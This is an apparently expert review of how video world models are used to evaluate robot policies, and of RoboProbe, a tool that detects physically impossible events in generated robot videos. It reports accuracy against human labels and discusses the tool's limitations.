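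World models can still rank policies well. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a world model to repeat evaluations from RoboArena, a leaderboard of tests on real robots. It used the same eight policies and starting conditions, and GPT-4o scored the videos. The results had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena's leaderboard. The comparison took 100 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors.

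*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.983, for six policies from the same leaderboard, with 90 sessions each. But its world model received each session's whole action sequence in advance, so the policies never had to react to generated images. If these were the actions recorded on the real robot, they may also have revealed the outcome, since a robot that reaches for the same spot twice probably missed the first time.

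World models' predicted success rates are less reliable than their rankings of policies. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's video model Veo 2 to a two-armed robot and checked its predictions in more than 1,600 real trials. The adapted model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately. When they tested the best version with new backgrounds, distracting objects and unfamiliar targets, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and the rank-violation measure from SimplerEnv was 0.06. However, the predicted rates were too low. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found the opposite error: both of its world models made tasks easier than they really were. Because the error can go in either direction, developers can't correct predicted rates without first testing their own world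 model against a real robot.

Generated video is especially attractive for safety tests because nobody can get hurt. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into photos of the scene and ran the policy in videos generated from them. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot in the video touched a person's hand, and the real robot did the same when they rebuilt the scene with physical props. They report only examples, so we can't tell how many of the predicted accidents would not happen on the real robot.

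### Failing at the wrong step

A world model with a good overall ranking can still be wrong about why policies fail. Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared seven world models with the RoboTwin simulator, using five policies on 20 tasks. Within each task, the best model's success rates had an average correlation of 0.597 with the simulator's. Two separate sets of simulator runs had a correlation of 0.942, so chance explains little of the gap. For how often policies failed at each stage of a task, the same model's correlation with the simulator was only 0.052, compared with 0.903 between the two sets of simulator runs.

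In one task, the robot had to arrange blocks by size. One policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulator rollouts and failed to place it in 16%. In videos generated by the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on these videos would try to improve placing, even though the policy failed more often at grasping in the simulator.

The world models also underestimated how fragile the policies were. Zhang, Tang and colleagues selected 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a small change had a large effect on success, and 95% of the predicted effects were too small. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven world models predicted an increase.

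These results show that ranking policies is easier than diagnosing them, although the reference here is a simulator with its own contact errors. They are consistent with the high leaderboard correlations, which compare policies across many tasks at once.

Some of the wrong predictions come from visible mistakes. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline world model often showed a completed task after a failed grasp, and its success rates were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Further training reduced the error to 7.1 points. A tool that detects such mistakes could exclude the affected videos from the success count.

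### Five checks

RoboProbe relies on three kinds of measurement. A mask marks the pixels that belong to an object, a track follows a point or object from frame to frame, and a 3D reconstruction estimates where the visible points are in space.

| Check | Error | Measurement | Role of vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact before motion | An object moves before anything touches it | Masks of the object and gripper, tracks of the object's outline | Judge contact in close-ups and look for unexplained motion in the whole video |
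| Object persistence | An object appears, duplicates or vanishes | Masks of the target object, linked into tracks | Look for any object that appears or duplicates |
| Solidity | One solid passes through another | 3D points and surfaces | Give the final verdict on selected frames |
| Robot rigidity | A rigid part of the robot changes shape | 3D points on each part | Locate the parts, but don't score them |
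| Object rigidity | A rigid object changes shape or appearance | Masks and small image patches | Rate the whole video, which counts for half the score |

**Contact before motion.** A gripper in front of a cup overlaps it in the image without touching it, so masks alone can't establish contact. The software therefore selects up to 12 moments when the two masks are closest and shows close-ups to a small vision-language model. The model returns the probability of contact, $P_C$, and the probability that contact is unclear, $P_U$. Each moment gets a score of

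$$s_t=100\left(P_C+\tfrac{1}{2}P_U\right)$$

The contact score $S$ is the highest $s_t$ among moments followed by motion of the object within 36 frames. Separately, Google's Gemini 4 Argon views 16 frames and estimates the probability $a$ that something moves without plausible contact. The final score combines the two:

$$V=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\rho(a)+1-\rho(S)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the percentile rank among all videos in the set. If $a$ is at the 90th percentile and $S$ at the 20th, $V$ is ½(0.9 + 0.8), or 0.85.

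Because $S$ is a maximum, a single good contact can make it high even if, for example, a cup slides by itself before the gripper catches and lifts it. Only Gemini's half of the score can reveal such an error. The software could not compute $S$ for 301 of the 884 videos used to test this check, so the ranking of those videos depended on Gemini alone.

**Object persistence.** The software tracks only the object that the robot is supposed to move. Gemini checks all the objects, but only for ones that appear or duplicate. Neither checks whether other objects vanish.

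**Solidity.** The software fits planes to the surfaces of a stationary object, such as the walls of a bin, and finds the edges another object would have to clear. A block that gradually disappears behind the front wall without clearing its edge may have passed through the wall. The software also selects frames in which at least a tenth of the block's points are clearly on each side of a wall. A block stays visible on either side of glass or clear plastic, so for these materials the software compares depths. Gemini then judges the selected frames.

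**Object rigidity.** The software compares ten later frames with an early, unobstructed view of the object. Following the same points throughout the video would be hard because the robot's hand hides at least half of the object at some point in 30% of videos. For each frame, the software averages the differences in the 1% of image patches that differ most. It then averages the worst frame's result with Gemini's rating. It skips towels, drawers and other objects that are soft or have moving parts.

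### Calculating robot rigidity

A robot arm bends only at its joints, so each link, the rigid part between two joints, should keep its shape. The software checks this by testing whether a rotation and a shift can explain the link's motion.

For link $k$, it first chooses an early frame in which the link is clearly visible and records the 3D position $a_i$ of each point $i$. For every later frame $t$, it finds the rotation $R$ and shift $d$ that best move these points to their new positions $b_i$. The distance that remains, divided by the length of the link $L_k$, is the point's deformation:

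$$r_i^k(t)=\frac{\|b_i-(R\,a_i+d)\|}{L_k}$$

The frame's score is the 90th percentile of these values, and the link's score is the highest frame score in the video:

$$s_k(t)=P_{90}\big(\{r_i^k(t)\}_i\big)\qquad\qquad S_k=\max_t\, s_k(t)$$

Suppose a forearm is 40 cm long and has 100 tracked points. In one frame, 80 points fit a rigid motion exactly, while 20 near the wrist are 4 cm out of place. Those 20 have a deformation of 4/40, or 0.1, so the 90th percentile is also 0.1. The forearm's score is then at least 0.1, even if the forearm looks normal in the next frame.

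If only five points were out of place, the 90th percentile would be 0. A few tracking errors therefore don't raise the score, but the score also misses small dents. Dividing by the link's length makes the score independent of the reconstruction's overall scale, which is hard to determine from a single video.

### Agreement with human labels

The test set, RP-Bench, has 761 generated videos and 130 real ones, covering 239 tasks from 12 public robot datasets. Two people independently labelled each generated video for all five errors and then discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, they agreed on 85.7% to 94.6% of videos, depending on the error. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.86 for persistence down to 0.67 for solidity, where even people find it hard to see whether one solid has passed through another.

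Yang and colleagues measure accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen video with an error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen video without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares RoboProbe with Gemini 4 Argon, the best general model they tested, which was given 16 evenly spaced frames. It also covers three checks from *MiraBench* (2026), a separate benchmark with its own human labels.

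| Check | RP-Bench: RoboProbe | RP-Bench: Gemini | MiraBench: RoboProbe | MiraBench: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact before motion | 0.889 | 0.800 | 0.763 | 0.748 |
| Object persistence | 0.957 | 0.919 | not tested | not tested |
| Solidity | 0.894 | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.736 |
| Robot rigidity | 0.851 | 0.795 | not tested | not tested |
| Object rigidity | 0.881 | 0.843 | 0.788 | 0.780 |
| **Average** | **0.894** | **0.828** | – | – |

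Gemini also contributes to four of RoboProbe's five scores, so the comparison mostly shows how much the measurements add. They add most for solidity, where Gemini answered the same basic question about better-chosen frames. Evenly spaced samples can miss a penetration, which may last only a few frames.

The advantage is much smaller on MiraBench, at 0.015 for contact and 0.008 for object rigidity. The contact result is very uncertain because the test included only eight videos with an error. RoboProbe's lead on new kinds of video may therefore be modest, except perhaps for solidity.

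A second program, the audit agent, looks for faulty masks and has the software repeat the measurement. It raised the average AUROC only from 0.892 to 0.894, but on 52 videos with repaired masks, the AUROC for contact rose from 0.791 to 0.923.

RoboProbe also reports when an error occurs. The reported time was a median of 0.5 to 7 frames, depending on the check, from the frame or interval that a person marked, so a reviewer can go almost directly to the error.

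### Five video generators

The next table gives the share of videos with an error. The first three result columns average all five error types. The last two compare the human labels with RoboProbe's results for solidity and robot rigidity.

| Generator | People | RoboProbe | Gemini | Solidity: people / RoboProbe | Robot rigidity: people / RoboProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 28.1% | 31.0% | 33.7% | 10.5% / 29.7% | 73.8% / 52.8% |
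| ABot-PhysWorld | 34.6% | 34.5% | 37.7% | 14.6% / 32.3% | 75.0% / 50.8% |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 38.3% | 37.8% | 43.9% | 11.4% / 28.8% | 91.7% / 61.5% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 39.8% | 43.5% | 44.2% | 21.6% / 38.4% | 55.6% / 40.7% |
| Wan2.2 5B | 66.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 53.1% / 66.4% | 82.4% / 69.6% |
| Real videos | assumed 0% | 12.2% | 8.4% | assumed 0% / 10.0% | assumed 0% / 12.6% |

The first three generators are world models built for robotics and similar uses, and the other two are general video generators. RoboProbe's and Gemini's averages both put the five in the same order as the human labels. RoboProbe does better on solidity alone. On the 130 tasks that all five generators attempted, its solidity ranking matches the human one perfectly, while Gemini's has a Kendall's τ of only 0.4 with it.

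The close match in the averages is partly luck. For ABot-PhysWorld, the average from RoboProbe is within 0.1 percentage points of the human figure, but RoboProbe overstates solidity errors by 18 points and understates robot deformation by 24, and these differences largely cancel out. A developer deciding what to fix needs the separate rates, which are often far off.

### Ranks, false alarms and wrong outcomes

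The scores for contact and persistence use percentile ranks, so they depend on which other videos are in the set. The same video might be at the 60th percentile in a set of poor videos and at the 90th in a set of good ones. Even if a new generator made no errors, its videos would still get ranks from low to high when ranked only against each other. Comparing two versions of a generator therefore requires ranking their videos together or against a fixed reference set.

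The error rates have a related problem, because Yang and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same videos they evaluated. When they set each generator's thresholds using only the other generators' videos and the real videos, the rates changed by at most 6.2 points. The rankings are therefore more reliable than the rates.

RoboProbe also raises many false alarms on real videos. It flags contact errors in 17.7% of them, only about five points below the 23.0% for videos from Cosmos3 Nano. Nobody labelled the real videos, which are assumed to contain no errors. This is reasonable because real objects obey physics, but a blurred or partly hidden grasp can look like motion without contact, so annotators might have marked errors in some real videos too. If so, the human error rates for generated videos are somewhat too high. The accuracy results barely depend on the assumption, because without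 the real videos RoboProbe's average AUROC is still 0.894 and Gemini's falls to 0.812.

The most important limitation for evaluating policies is that a plausible video can show the wrong outcome. Suppose again that the policy closes its gripper 2 cm short of the cup. A world model could show the gripper moving those 2 cm and grasping the cup perfectly. The video would pass all five checks, but the policy would get credit for a grasp it didn't make.

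RP-Bench can't detect this because its generators received only a first frame and a text description, with no robot actions. In 95 of the videos, another robot arm or a human hand did the task while the original robot stood still. Yang and colleagues leave these videos out of the robot-rigidity results, but the videos can still pass the other checks.

*MiraBench* tests whether the outcome in a generated video follows from the robot's actions, including actions that should make it fail. It finds that good-looking videos often don't follow the actions and that many world models are biased towards success. Failing RoboProbe can be a reason to reject a video, but a video that passes still needs to be checked against the actions.

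### Running the video's actions in a simulator

*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) extracts the actions from a generated video, runs them in a simulator, and checks whether they complete the task, rather than judging the images. For videos of robots, an inverse dynamics model compares consecutive frames and estimates how the joints moved between them. For videos of human hands, software reconstructs the hand and converts its pose into gripper movements.

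Running a generated video's movements in a simulator can expose errors that look harmless in the video. In one video, the robot's fingers touch an object without gripping it, yet the object rises. In the simulator, the same movement fails to lift it. The best model without special training, Wan 2.6, averaged 22.5% success across eight robot tasks. A version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 trained on 50 demonstrations per task averaged about 49%.

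A run can fail because of an extraction error even when the video is physically correct. *RoboWM-Bench* checked this with videos of real robots that had completed the task. With an inverse dynamics model trained only on real recordings, 71.4% of the extracted action sequences succeeded in the simulator. Pretraining the model in simulation raised the share to 95.7%, and the method for human hands reached 97.1%.

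The simulator probably did not cause these failures. When the researchers replayed the original commands from 70 successful and 70 failed real attempts, every simulated outcome matched the real one.

But these checks used clean videos of real robots. Yang and colleagues point out that extraction can fail when a generated arm is deformed, which is common in RP-Bench. The hand may appear to reach the cup while the estimated joint angles put the real hand somewhere else. *KineBench* (2026) recovers the hand's position and orientation in 3D instead of using a learned inverse dynamics model, but a distorted hand can cause errors with that method too.

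Whether such a failure should count depends on what the video is for. A video used to train a robot must yield actions that work, so it has failed if they don't, whatever the cause. But someone using a video to predict whether a policy would succeed already has the policy's actions and doesn't need to extract them from the images.

Running the actions also tests only the robot's motion. If a second cup appears on the shelf in the video, the run can still succeed because the simulator contains only one cup. RoboProbe could detect the extra cup, but it would not detect that the arm's movements were slightly too short to reach the first one. To find out how often errors in extracting the actions from the video cause a run to fail, researchers could distort the arm in real videos whose actions they know and measure how many runs then fail.
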